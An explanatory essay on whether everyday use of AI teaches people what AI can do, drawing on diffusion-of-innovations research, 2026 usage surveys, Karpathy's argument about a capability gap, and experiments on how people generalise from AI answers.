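# How using AI changes what people believe it can do, and whether that understanding spreads on its own

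## What it means to understand AI capabilities, and how a change in understanding can be shown

Public understanding of AI capabilities is what people outside the AI industry believe AI systems can do, and how closely those beliefs match the facts, which is called calibration. A capability is something an AI system can do when a person uses it well, whether or not anyone uses it that way. For example, a manager who thinks AI can draft a contract but cannot check one is well calibrated only if AI can in fact do the first and not the second.

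Workers choosing what training to take and voters weighing a law on AI rely on some idea of what the technology can do. Many have used AI, though few have had any instruction in it. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) cites survey figures showing that 43% of US workers used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) in their jobs by early 2026. If AI keeps entering workplaces at this rate, will people learn what it can do without being taught?

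Two people can both have plenty of experience with AI and come away with opposite views. In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, a column for the news site Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2026) sketch a mid-career manager who uses AI as a search engine and to tidy emails, and doesn't see what the fuss is about. They also sketch a data scientist at the AI company Anthropic who watches new models improve all day and is sometimes frightened by them. The column offers no measurements to support these sketches, but they give reason to doubt that use alone brings people to the same conclusion.

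### Four things that surveys often run together

When a headline announces that people "understand" AI better than they did, it may refer to any of four things.

One sense of understanding AI is having heard of it. A pollster might ask, "Before today, had you heard of AI chatbots such as ChatGPT?" A pollster who hears yes learns almost nothing about what the respondent thinks a chatbot is good for.

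Another is knowing what AI can do now. A pollster could ask, "Can any AI system today beat the best human contestants in some of the hardest intellectual competitions?" This question has a right answer on the day it is asked. (The answer has been yes since at least November 2025, when OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described such systems.) A good set of questions would also include tasks at which AI still fails. Otherwise a respondent who believes AI can do everything would get full marks, and a rise in the average score could reflect either more knowledge or more credulity.

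Expectations about AI's future are separate from an understanding of what it can do now. A typical item in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is "Estimate what percentage of your work you could fully delegate to Claude", the company's AI model, as of twelve months from now. Nobody can check the answer until then. People who agree about the present can also disagree sharply about the future. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put largely the same questions to US adults and to Anthropic's staff. The two groups saw AI's present abilities in much the same way, yet 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Treating that last question as a test of what people know about today's AI would greatly overstate the gap between the groups, which is small.

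Other survey questions measure approval, such as "On the whole, is the spread of AI a good thing or a bad thing?", and so do questions about hopes and fears. In the first wave of its Public Record survey, which reached nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared AI would cost people their jobs. Some of these respondents probably think AI is very capable, but others may think employers will replace staff with a poor substitute because it is cheap. Researchers cannot tell the two groups apart from answers to a question about fear.

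### Rogers's three kinds of knowledge

The standard account of how innovations spread is Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962, which drew together hundreds of studies of farmers, doctors, teachers and villagers. Rogers divides adoption into five stages: a person learns of an innovation, forms an attitude to it, decides whether to adopt it, puts it to use, and later confirms or reverses the decision. Knowledge, attitude and practice are distinct, so a person can know about an innovation and favour it without using it. In surveys of parents in countries such as India and Pakistan, 80% or more said they knew about family planning methods and favoured using them, but only 15 to 20% had adopted any.

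Rogers distinguishes three kinds of knowledge within the knowledge stage. Awareness-knowledge is knowing that the innovation exists. How-to knowledge is knowing how to use it properly, such as how much to apply and when. Principles knowledge is knowing why it works, as germ theory explains why vaccination works.

Awareness can reach nearly everyone because it takes no effort. People hear of new things through advertising, news and gossip they did not look for, and hearing once is enough. In a classic study of hybrid corn, almost all the Iowa farmers had heard of the new seed before more than a handful were planting it. The lag between awareness and adoption grew as a weed spray spread among other Iowa farmers: 10% had adopted it 1.7 years after 10% had heard of it, and 92% had adopted it 3.1 years after 92% had heard of it.

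How-to knowledge spreads less easily because each person has to acquire it, usually by trying the innovation, and more complex innovations require more of it. Rogers observes that people who start without enough how-to knowledge tend to reject the innovation or give it up. Principles knowledge is even rarer. Most people can use a new tool without it, so they have little reason to seek it, and the salespeople and advisers who promote innovations mostly regard teaching it as a job for schools. Yet Rogers thinks it helps people judge later innovations, which is important for AI because it changes every few months.

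AI fits this scheme, except that knowing how to use it is much harder to separate from knowing what it can do. Hybrid corn had one purpose, so a farmer who had heard of it generally knew what it was for, even without knowing how to plant it. A general-purpose AI system has thousands of purposes, and what a user sees it do depends on what the user asks. Someone with little how-to knowledge therefore sees a weaker system than a skilled user does, and may take the weakness for a fact about AI.

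### The case for unaided spread, and the steps it needs

AI companies have factored into their reasoning about product releases the expectation that people will learn about AI by living with it. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for releasing successively stronger systems because a gradual transition gives people "time to understand what's happening" and lets them "personally experience the benefits and downsides".

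Diffusion research lends this some support. People trust their own trials and those of their peers more than they trust experts. When a new antibiotic came out, most doctors in one well-known study first heard of it from drug companies, but they relied on colleagues' experience to judge it. In a field experiment in Iowa, giving farmers a free trial of a weed spray shortened the time they took to decide by about a year. What early users learn also seems to reach later ones. Iowa farmers who adopted hybrid corn before 1939 first planted it on 15% of their corn acreage, as a test. Those who started in 1941 or 1942 planted it on 90% straight away, apparently because their neighbours had already tested it.

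People who think understanding of AI spreads on its own can argue that AI has all these advantages and more. Anyone can try a chatbot for free, in ordinary language, on a problem whose answer they can judge themselves. Several hundred million people do this every week and talk about it, which, on this view, should teach the public more than any campaign could.

The comparison with corn makes the argument look stronger than it is, though, for two reasons. American farmers had help from a public extension service, founded in 1914, whose agents in each county brought them research results. By the early 1980s, it was spending around $600 million a year. Corn also stayed the same while people learned about it. Rogers discusses the problem of innovations that change, using the example of the pocket calculator, whose price fell from about $250 in 1972 to about $10 within a few years. He wonders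 whether the cheap calculator of 1976 was really the same innovation. AI's abilities have changed as well as its price, so hearing a neighbour's opinion from two years ago may be worse than hearing none.

For understanding to spread by itself through a whole population, then, five things have to happen:

1. People meet capable AI. The systems they use must be near the best available, and people must give them work that is hard enough to bring out what they can do.
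2. People draw sound conclusions, without mistaking one lucky success or one silly error for the general rule.
3. People revise what they believed before, even when the new evidence is unwelcome.
4. People pass the result on to those who use AI little or not at all.
5. People keep up as AI improves, which means repeating the whole exercise.

Most people can fail to complete a series of steps like this even when most succeed at each one. Suppose that 80% of people succeed at each of the four steps that concern their own experience (meeting capable AI, concluding soundly, revising and keeping up), and that success at each step is independent of the others. Then only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, succeed at all four. In reality the same people would probably do well at several steps, which would raise the figure. But many others would still depend on hearing about AI from someone else,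 which is why the list also includes passing on what one has learned.

Two and a half years after it set out the case for gradual release, OpenAI wrote that most of the world still thought of AI as "chatbots and better search", and called the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do "immense". OpenAI gave no survey evidence for this, and as a company that sells AI, it has an interest in saying that customers underrate it. Still, the statement is awkward for OpenAI if it expected release alone to teach people what AI can do.

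### Exposure is not use

Meeting capable AI is the step that published statistics most easily exaggerate, because "exposure" has two meanings. Rogers uses it to mean coming across an innovation. Labour economists use "occupational exposure" to mean their estimate of how much of a job's work AI could do or speed up, calculated from the job's tasks, so a translator who has never opened a chatbot still works in a highly exposed occupation.

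Henseke compared occupations' estimated exposure to AI with workers' actual use of it, drawing on a 2024 face-to-face survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Overall, 12% used generative AI for their job, with national figures ranging from under 3% to about a quarter. Workers in more exposed occupations were much more likely to use it, so the exposure estimates are informative. But AI, Henseke writes, "does not diffuse passively along exposure lines". The link between exposure and use was stronger among graduates, people whose work involved abstract reasoning, and those with a say in workplace decisions. Women used AI less than men, and the gap was mostly in the occupations with the highest exposure. Henseke also cites earlier work in Denmark by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found such a gap even between men and women doing similar tasks in the same workplace.

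Findings about people in exposed jobs therefore can't be treated as findings about people who have used AI. If beliefs in those jobs shift, the cause may be hands-on use or worried conversations among colleagues who have never tried the technology.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Most evidence on AI use and belief comes from surveys that compare users with non-users at a single point in time. The people who chose to use AI may have differed from the rest before they began, so a difference in belief between the two groups doesn't show that using AI caused it.

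A researcher gives each of 100 workers a list of ten tasks and asks how many of the tasks AI can do. The 40 workers who follow news about AI each answer seven, and the 60 who don't each answer four. The firm then offers a chatbot to anyone who wants it. Thirty of the 40 news-followers start using it, but only 10 of the other 60 do, and using it changes nobody's answer.

| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
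| Follow AI news (answer: 7 tasks) | 30 | 10 |
| Do not follow it (answer: 4 tasks) | 10 | 50 |
| Average answer | 6.25 | 4.5 |

A survey taken now would correctly find that users credit AI with 1.75 more tasks than non-users do, but using AI caused none of this difference.

The same caution applies to surveys that only question users. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduces a survey, launched in April, meant partly to find out whether people's use of AI shapes their expectations. Roughly 9,700 Claude users answered, according to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, and about 4% of them believed Claude could already do their entire job. All of them had chosen to use Claude. Even if the heavier users among them expected more of it, they might have become heavy users because they expected more. Rogers made the general point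 about research on innovations decades ago, that a one-time survey can show which things are correlated but not which came first.

A panel study questions the same people more than once. In the invented firm, asking everybody before and after the chatbot arrived would expose the mistake by showing that no one's answer had changed. But panels can still mislead about causes. Suppose a television documentary about AI airs between the two rounds, and the news-followers all watch it and raise their answer from seven to eight. Because a larger share of users follow the news, the users' average rises by 0.75 and the non-users' by only 0.17. The change is real and larger among users, but the documentary caused all of it. Repeated polls of fresh samples are weaker still, because they can show whether the public's views as a whole have changed, but not which people changed their minds or why.

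Random assignment solves this problem. If the firm had drawn 50 names by lot and given the chatbot only to them, each half would have contained, on average, 20 news-followers and 30 others. Both halves would have started at 5.2 and risen to 5.6 after the documentary, and the researcher would have correctly concluded that the chatbot made no difference. Chance can still make two small groups unequal, so a real experiment needs enough people to rule that out. An information treatment works the same way, except that researchers randomly choose who receives a piece of information, such as an expert forecast, and compare beliefs afterwards.

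The choice of method can also matter in real studies. Henseke compares two findings about AI and work. In Denmark, about 8% of chatbot users said AI had brought them entirely new tasks. But in an experiment by Dillon and colleagues (2025), workers with access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant spent less time on email, while the amount and mix of their tasks did not change. The studies took place in different countries and measured different things, so the experiment does not refute the Danish users' reports. Henseke worries that people whose jobs were already changing may be the ones who take up AI and then report the change. Similarly, someone whose opinion of AI was already rising could take it up and then report a changed opinion.

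Experiments have limits too. Researchers can give people access to a chatbot but cannot make them use it. If half the group given access never opens the chatbot, comparing the groups will understate its effect on those who used it. Most experiments are also short, and their results apply only to the tool the researchers supplied. People given a weak chatbot may correctly learn that it is weak without learning more about what the best systems can do.

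## Which AI people actually meet

About half of American adults use AI, and about half of American workers use it in their jobs at least a few times a year. Far fewer pay for it, use agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) or give it difficult technical work. Users who do none of these three things may never have seen the abilities that most impress specialists.

### How many people use AI

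Recent estimates of AI use among American adults run from 49% to 65%. The lowest comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people, and the highest from *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), which reports an Elon University survey of 1,505. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) and the March wave of Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) fall in between. NORC's newest figures are older than the report's date suggests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, surveyed 2,021 adults, and Ipsos (2026), which ran the poll, published the full questionnaire and results.

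Data on AI use at work come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers adults aged 18 to 64. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives the wording of the Real-Time Population Survey's question, and *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports the survey's result for May.

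| Source | Date | Question or measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORC | Nov 2025 | "How often do you use AI for personal activities in your everyday life?" | 62% at least occasionally, 21% daily |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Feb 2026 | Whether people ever use a chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot | 49% |
| Ipsos | Mar 2026 | "Which of the following AI services have you used in the past week?" | 50% at least one |
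| Rainie and Anderson | May 2026 | Use of a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) in the past week | 65% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Feb 2026 | Whether workers use chatbots for tasks at work | 38% of workers |
| Nordqvist | May 2026 | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | 45.2% of workers |
| Gallup | Aug 2026 | How often employees use AI in their role | 53% a few times a year or more, 32% a few times a week or more, 16% daily |

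Pew's figure for people who ever use AI is slightly lower than Epoch AI's for people who used it in the past week, though the first group should include the second. The surveys counted different things. Pew asked only about chatbots, while Epoch AI's Ipsos questionnaire listed services by brand, and respondents could tick Google Gemini after only seeing an AI-written answer at the top of a Google search. In a follow-up question, 47% of Gemini's users said they had encountered it that way. Pew asked about search summaries separately, and 60% of adults said they read them. Counting those readers as AI users would have raised Pew's figure from 49% to at least 60%.

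NORC let respondents decide what "AI" meant, so someone who had never opened a chatbot could count using a phone's voice assistant. If everyone counted such features, nearly everyone would be a user. The think tank Brookings cites a study from late 2024 in which about 99% of Americans used a product with AI features every week, but only 36% realised that these products used AI.

The gap between Epoch AI's 50% and Elon's 65% is harder to explain. Both surveys asked about the past week, and they took place about ten weeks apart. Growth is unlikely to explain a 15-point difference, since the share of workers using generative AI rose by less than five points in the six months to May. Search summaries can't be the whole explanation either, because Elon's figures are higher for every chatbot that both surveys reported, including Claude (9% against 3%). SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) also found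 65% in May. The most likely remaining cause is how the pollsters recruited respondents and asked the question. It seems safest to say that between half and two-thirds of American adults used AI weekly in the spring of 2026.

Small wording changes can also make results harder to compare over time. The October wave of Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), which begins a monthly series, asks about the "past 7 days", while earlier waves asked about the "past week". Epoch AI warns that such changes may affect the answers.

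Estimates of how many people use AI at work depend mostly on how much use a pollster requires to count someone as a user. Gallup's 53% includes people who use it only a few times a year. That figure has grown from 45% a year earlier, when Kemp, in *AI Use at Work Rises*, also reported daily use of 10%. The share of work hours that involve AI is a stricter measure than either of these. According to Nordqvist, generative AI accounted for only 6.3% of all work hours in May 2026.

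Use is also concentrated in certain groups. Gallup found that 44% of employees in technology used AI daily, as did 29% in finance and 24% in professional services. In the other seven industries, the figure was between 8% and 17%. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. They also found that 66% of people with high incomes used chatbots, compared with 41% of people with low incomes.

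### Free, built-in and mostly casual

Most people who use AI don't pay for it. In March 2026, 4% of American adults paid for ChatGPT themselves and 3% had a subscription through an employer or school, according to Ipsos. Both figures were 3% for Gemini and 1% for Claude. Microsoft's Copilot had the most subscribers, with 5% paying for it themselves and 10% getting it through an employer or school.

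Of the 2,021 respondents, 490 (24%) reported a paid subscription to at least one of six leading AI services. This figure overstates how many people use paid AI. Of the 490, 314 had Copilot, which Microsoft bundles with its office software, and more adults had a paid Copilot subscription (15%) than had used any form of Copilot in the past week (11%).

In April 2025 only an estimated 5% of ChatGPT's users paid, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. The rest mainly used free models that usually fell far short of the best, and they faced tight limits when they could use a top model. The paying share looks higher in 2026, when the 7% of American adults who said they had a ChatGPT subscription would be more than a fifth of the 31% who had used it in the past week. Some of the gap could come from growth, or from differences between Americans and other users, but some is probably confusion,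 since 30% of those who said they had a subscription did not know which plan it was.

Many people don't know which model has answered them, either. Ipsos asked AI users how often a service had switched them to a less capable or slower version. Of those asked, 57% said never, 18% said at least once or twice a month, and a quarter weren't sure. Someone who isn't sure could easily blame AI in general for a fallback model's mistakes.

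Few people use agents. Only 9% of AI users in the March survey, or between 4% and 5% of all adults, had ever used a system that completed tasks autonomously. In Rainie and Anderson's Elon survey in May, 20% of users said they had built a custom AI agent. That is more than twice the share who had ever used one in the March survey, so some of Elon's respondents were probably thinking of a chatbot to which they had given standing instructions, which is much simpler. When Pew asked people what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots and fewer than 0.5% mentioned agents.

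Much of the AI that people meet is built into other products. Among people who had used Copilot in the past week, 61% had used it inside another Microsoft product such as Word or Teams. For Meta AI, 55% had used it inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger. People can overlook this kind of AI. In a Pew survey, 10% of adults said they weren't sure whether they ever read AI search summaries.

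Most people who use AI use it lightly. In the Ipsos survey, 62% of users gave it only one or two quick tasks even on the day they used it most, and 6% used it heavily. The most common purpose was looking things up (80% had done this), followed by writing or editing text (59%). Only 37% had ever used AI for technical work such as maths, data analysis or programming.

Use at work is only slightly more demanding. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026) found that in the second quarter of 2026, 51% of employees who used AI at work used it for writing and editing, 49% for search or research, and 16% each for coding and automation. Workers also rarely let AI do a whole task. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) covers ten common work tasks. Software design had the highest use of AI, at 57% of those who did the task, and the largest share of workers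 who let AI do all or nearly all of it, at 10%. That share was below 7% for each of the other nine tasks.

People on paid AI plans are more likely to use AI heavily for work. *AI is a common workplace tool* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that among employed AI users, 38% of those on free plans used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for themselves and 76% of those whose employer paid. Better tools may lead people to use AI for work, or people with demanding work may look for better tools. Either way, people who bring AI their hardest problems tend to have stronger models, while casual users tend to give weaker models easier tasks.

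### Karpathy's argument

Axios' *The three realities of AI* reported on an April 2026 X post by Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had led AI work at Tesla. Karpathy argued that differences in which models people use and what work they give them had opened "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability".

Karpathy wrote that many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode, seen it make silly mistakes and let that settle their opinion of AI. But these products ran on outdated models. The blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode used a much older and weaker model than the best available, although people naturally expect an AI they can talk to aloud to be the smartest. When asked when its training data ended, the voice mode gave a date of April 2024, two years earlier. A model's account of itself is weak evidence, but this answer is consistent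 with what Karpathy described.

On this view, giving everyone the newest model would not close the gap, because AI has improved faster at some kinds of work than at others. Developers improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best for tasks like programming, where a computer can run tests to check the result, and less well for tasks like writing a letter of condolence, where no such test can settle whether the result is good. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* connects this to an earlier essay by Karpathy, which argued that the easier a task's results are to verify, the easier the task is to automate.

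Karpathy's other reason was commercial. Technical work is worth more to business customers, so AI companies put most of their people on making models better at it. Someone who asks the latest model for a recipe or for advice about a difficult colleague may therefore notice little change since last year.

Professionals who use the newest models for programming, maths or research have a quite different experience. They use them inside agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and by April 2026 they could watch an agent spend an hour reorganising an entire code base or find security flaws by itself. Karpathy thought both groups were right about what they had seen, since the voice mode did fumble easy questions and Codex did finish long, difficult jobs.

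### How well the usage data support it

The surveys support much of what Karpathy assumed about access. In March 2026, most people who used AI used it briefly and for free, and more than nine in ten had never used an agent. However, none of the surveys recorded which model people used, so the number who relied on an outdated one is unknown.

Pew's figures don't separate out the people Karpathy mainly had in mind, those who tried a chatbot, were disappointed and gave up. In 2024 Pew asked whether respondents had ever used a chatbot, which would have counted these people as users, but in 2026 it asked whether people "ever use" one, which groups them with people who have never tried. Of the non-users in 2026, 45% named distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason for not using them, and 67% thought they were unlikely to use one in the next 12 months. Some may distrust chatbots because of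 an old trial and others because of hearsay. The figures don't show how many are in each group, which matters for Karpathy's argument.

Among AI users, 37% have tried AI for technical tasks at least once, but that figure would include a parent checking a child's fractions. Coding at work is a narrower measure. By Kemp's figures, 52% of employees used AI and 16% of those used it for coding, or about 8% of all employees. No survey has measured how many people meet all of Karpathy's conditions by using the newest models, inside agents, for professional technical work. If respondents answered the question about agents accurately, such people made up at most 4% or 5% of adults in March 2026.

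The claim that AI has improved most in technical work is about the models, so surveys of users can't establish it. The closest evidence is users' reports of their own productivity. Gallup found that 77% of employees who used AI for coding or for automation said it had made them more productive, compared with 68% of those who used it for writing and 65% of those who used it for search. We would expect that order from Karpathy's argument, but the differences are modest given how far apart he suggests the two groups' experiences of AI are.

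The rest of the argument is based on impressions. Karpathy relied on posts in an X feed, where people with strong views on AI are probably overrepresented, and did not measure anyone's beliefs. Axios divided people into power users, doubters and "resisters", who understand AI and want nothing to do with it, but it gave no counts either. If resisters exist, a person's hostility to AI is weak evidence that they have encountered only the less capable kind.

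### How fast experience goes out of date

People who judge AI by an old trial miss later improvements, whose size can be roughly estimated. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores, according to Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

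An accountant might have spent a week in June 2025 testing the best model then available and not used AI since. By December 2026, 18 months later, the accountant would be judging AI by a level about 21 points too low, at 14 points a year.

This calculation assumes that the accountant used the best public model and gave it tasks hard enough to show what it could do. If the accountant used a free model that was already six months behind the best, the shortfall grows by 7 points, to 28. The calculation also assumes that the index rose steadily, but it actually jumps as new models come out.

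The assumption that the accountant makes no allowance for progress is more doubtful. Someone who reads that AI has improved a great deal can revise an old impression without opening a chatbot, though probably not in much detail. This is one way hearing about AI could correct impressions that using it has not.

The 21 points are an average over many kinds of work. If Karpathy is right about where the gains lie, the accountant has missed more than the average suggests in programming and less in everyday advice. The points are also not percentages, and they don't translate into a number of tasks or jobs that AI can newly do.

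### Upgrades that nobody asked for, and models that nobody can try

A good counterargument is that understanding could spread unaided because AI products can improve without their users doing anything. An Iowa farmer who wanted better corn had to buy new seed, but a chatbot runs on its maker's computers, and the maker can replace the model overnight. Search summaries and built-in assistants can improve in the same way, which brings newer AI to people who never went looking for it. Six in ten American adults read AI search summaries, more than use chatbots.

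If the maker of a free product always keeps it about six months behind the best one, people who keep using it stay about 7 points behind, while the accountant falls another 14 points behind every year. Free access therefore helps keep people up to date, even if they never catch up completely.

The reply is weaker for some products than for others. A company can leave an old model in place for a long time, as happened with voice mode, even in a product that many people assume is its best. A better model is also hard to notice for users who ask only easy questions, such as how to remove a wine stain, because the old model already answered those well. And upgrades don't reach people who have stopped using chatbots or never started. About half of American adults did not use chatbots in February 2026, and most of those had no plans to start.

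Using AI also cannot teach people about models they can't access. Developers train and test new models before releasing them, and sometimes hold them back. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Staff at an AI company can therefore see abilities that are not available to subscribers. The 21-point estimate leaves out these abilities because it compares only public models with each other. Users can learn about them only from what developers, outside testers and journalists report.

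## What people conclude from using AI

Even people who use the best model available see it attempt only a tiny fraction of the tasks they could give it. For example, a landlord asks a chatbot to explain a clause in a lease and correctly judges that the explanation is right. The landlord still has to guess whether the chatbot could work out how much rent a tenant owes or draft a notice that would stand up in court, and that guess can be wrong.

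People have a lifetime's practice at guessing what others can do from what they have seen them do. Someone who can do calculus, for example, can nearly always add up a bill. Such rules often fail for AI, which does well at some tasks and badly at others that look similar, or even easier, to people. This uneven pattern of abilities is called a jagged frontier. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT passing a business-school course but failing to count the letter r in "strawberry". It also cites a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which highly trained consultants lost productivity with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether it could do a task well.

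### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule by which people make these guesses the human generalization function. It takes a question that a person has seen a model answer, together with the answer, and gives the person's belief about a different question. In their notation, b(x | f) is the probability that a person gives beforehand to model f answering question x correctly. After the person has seen the model answer another question, x′, the probability becomes b(x | x′, f). The difference is what the person has concluded:

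Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

If the landlord gives the chatbot a 60% chance of calculating the arrears correctly, and raises this to 75% after reading its explanation of the lease, Δ is 15 percentage points. If the landlord thinks explaining leases has nothing to do with arithmetic, Δ is zero.

People use AI for the tasks they think it can do, so a model's usefulness depends partly on how well they guess. Vafa and colleagues give an example in which a stronger model leads to worse results because the user overestimates it. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Suppose a user has ten questions of each kind. The user works out that the first model can only do arithmetic, gives it those ten questions and gets ten right answers. After seeing the second model succeed at multivariable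 calculus, the user trusts it with all thirty questions and gets twenty right answers and ten wrong ones.

The second model gives this user ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones, so the user is better off with it only if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good. That may be true for party ideas, but it is unlikely for drug doses.

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people generalise. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks that researchers use to test AI. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions prompted no revision, so the researchers trained a small language model to predict which pairs would prompt one, and concentrated on those.

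People were more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer. The trained model estimated the average chance of a revision at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, it predicted that seeing an AI get a basic question about colour right would barely change people's expectations for a hard chemistry question, but that seeing it get the colour question wrong would probably change them.

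Vafa and colleagues then compared these predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, the beliefs fitted GPT-4 best, at 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a small model called Alpaca worst, at 0.47. When wrong answers counted so heavily that a user would rely on a model only if 99% sure of it, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379 to Alpaca's 0.392. That gap is small, all eight models are now old, and the beliefs came from the trained model, not from people who had watched GPT-4 at work. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that better models are automatically easier to judge.

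Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion using only a mathematical model in which workers decide how much effort to put into each project they do with AI. Workers who overrate the AI cut their effort too far, and over some range a more capable AI lowers their total output. Those who underrate it put too much effort into each project but still gain from every improvement in the AI, though more slowly. If the model is right, overrating AI is more dangerous than underrating it.

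### Judging AI as one would judge a student

Dreyfuss and Raux think people generalise by "human projection", assuming that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI, and then judging AI the way a teacher judges a student.

Suppose a teacher meets a new student who is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong students get 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right. Weak students get 80% and 15%. After a single answer, Bayes' rule tells the teacher to revise as follows:

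| What the student did | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Got an easy question right | 55% |
| Got a hard question right | 80% |
| Got a hard question wrong | 32% |
| Got an easy question wrong | 9% |

A teacher is right to count a mistake on an easy question more heavily against a student than a mistake on a hard one. The same reasoning misleads people about an AI system whose mistakes are unrelated to what humans find difficult.

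Dreyfuss and Raux found such a case in 414 multiple-choice maths questions from an international school test. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of them right, and did about equally well on questions that most people could answer and questions that most people could not. Getting an easy question wrong was therefore no worse a sign of its ability than getting a hard one wrong.

In their experiment, 911 people each tried ten of the questions and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had got each one right. The average estimate was 80%, which was almost exactly right. But people put the chance at around 90% for the easiest questions and 65% for the hardest, while ChatGPT got roughly 80% of both right. They trusted it too little on the hard questions, where they most needed help. They would still have appeared well calibrated in a survey that asked only how good ChatGPT was at maths.

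Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail at one more question and revised an earlier estimate. As the theory predicts, failing an easy question lowered their confidence in ChatGPT more than failing a hard one, and the study's estimates imply a difference of about 5 percentage points. Succeeding at a hard question raised confidence about 13 points more than succeeding at an easy one. So failures on easy questions did lower trust too far, but successes on hard questions misled people more.

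A second experiment tested whether these errors disappear with practice. For each of 60 maths questions, participants chose whether to rely on a human or an AI, then learned whether the answer was correct. Half the questions were of a type that humans found easy and got right 78% of the time. Humans got only 23% of the other half right, while the AI got 66% of both types right. Colours marked the two types, so the best policy was to use humans for one colour and the AI for the other.

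After all 60 rounds, only 55% of the participants who had worked with a human-like AI, which had a name and typed out its answers, settled on the best policy. Another 34% chose the AI for everything. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented the same AI as a neutral "black box", 73% found the best policy and 15% chose the AI for everything. The researchers think the human-like version encouraged people to assume, as they would about a person, that if it beat them at the hard questions it must also beat them at the easy ones.

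Some of these participants may just have been unlucky, because a 12-point gap between human and AI is hard to detect in thirty tries. If someone split the thirty easy questions evenly between the two, chance alone would typically move the observed gap by about 16 points. Both groups faced this difficulty, though, so it doesn't explain why the human-like AI misled more people. The size of that effect is uncertain because each group had fewer than 60 people.

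Dreyfuss and Raux also tested their idea on Dewey, a real chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes. All the answers were equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might have made. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a reasonable misunderstanding, but a recommendation for baby food is not.

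The unreasonable mistakes lowered parents' belief in Dewey's performance by 80% more than the reasonable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw unreasonable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Few in either group went on to use it (1.3% and 3.3%, or about 6 people and 15). Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the parents who rejected it because of an unreasonable mistake probably missed out on a good tool.

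### One ability or many

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people who have seen AI do several kinds of work form a separate opinion of its ability at each. In January 2023, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either an AI system or another person. Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores. The researchers had chosen AI systems and people with similar scores on each topic, so participants had no good reason to judge the two differently.

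Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates by adapting item response theory, which test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its basic form, the expected score depends on ability minus difficulty. They applied it to the abilities participants seemed to have in mind, and asked whether one general ability or four separate ones better explained the estimates.

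Four worked better, so people noticed that the AI was stronger in some topics than in others. But they expected an AI that was good or bad at one topic to be similar at the others, much more than they expected this of a person, even after seeing scores that showed otherwise. For example, participants who saw a weak AI lowered their estimates for all four topics after the first round, although on average they had already underestimated it at maths and video games.

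More feedback did not fully correct people's estimates of overall performance, which changed quickly over the first four to six sets and only slowly after that. At the end, people still rated a strong AI about 0.6 questions out of 12 higher than an equally strong person. Their expectations of the AI had been high from the start. Those who never saw any scores expected the AI to beat them by 3 questions and another person to beat them by only 0.8.

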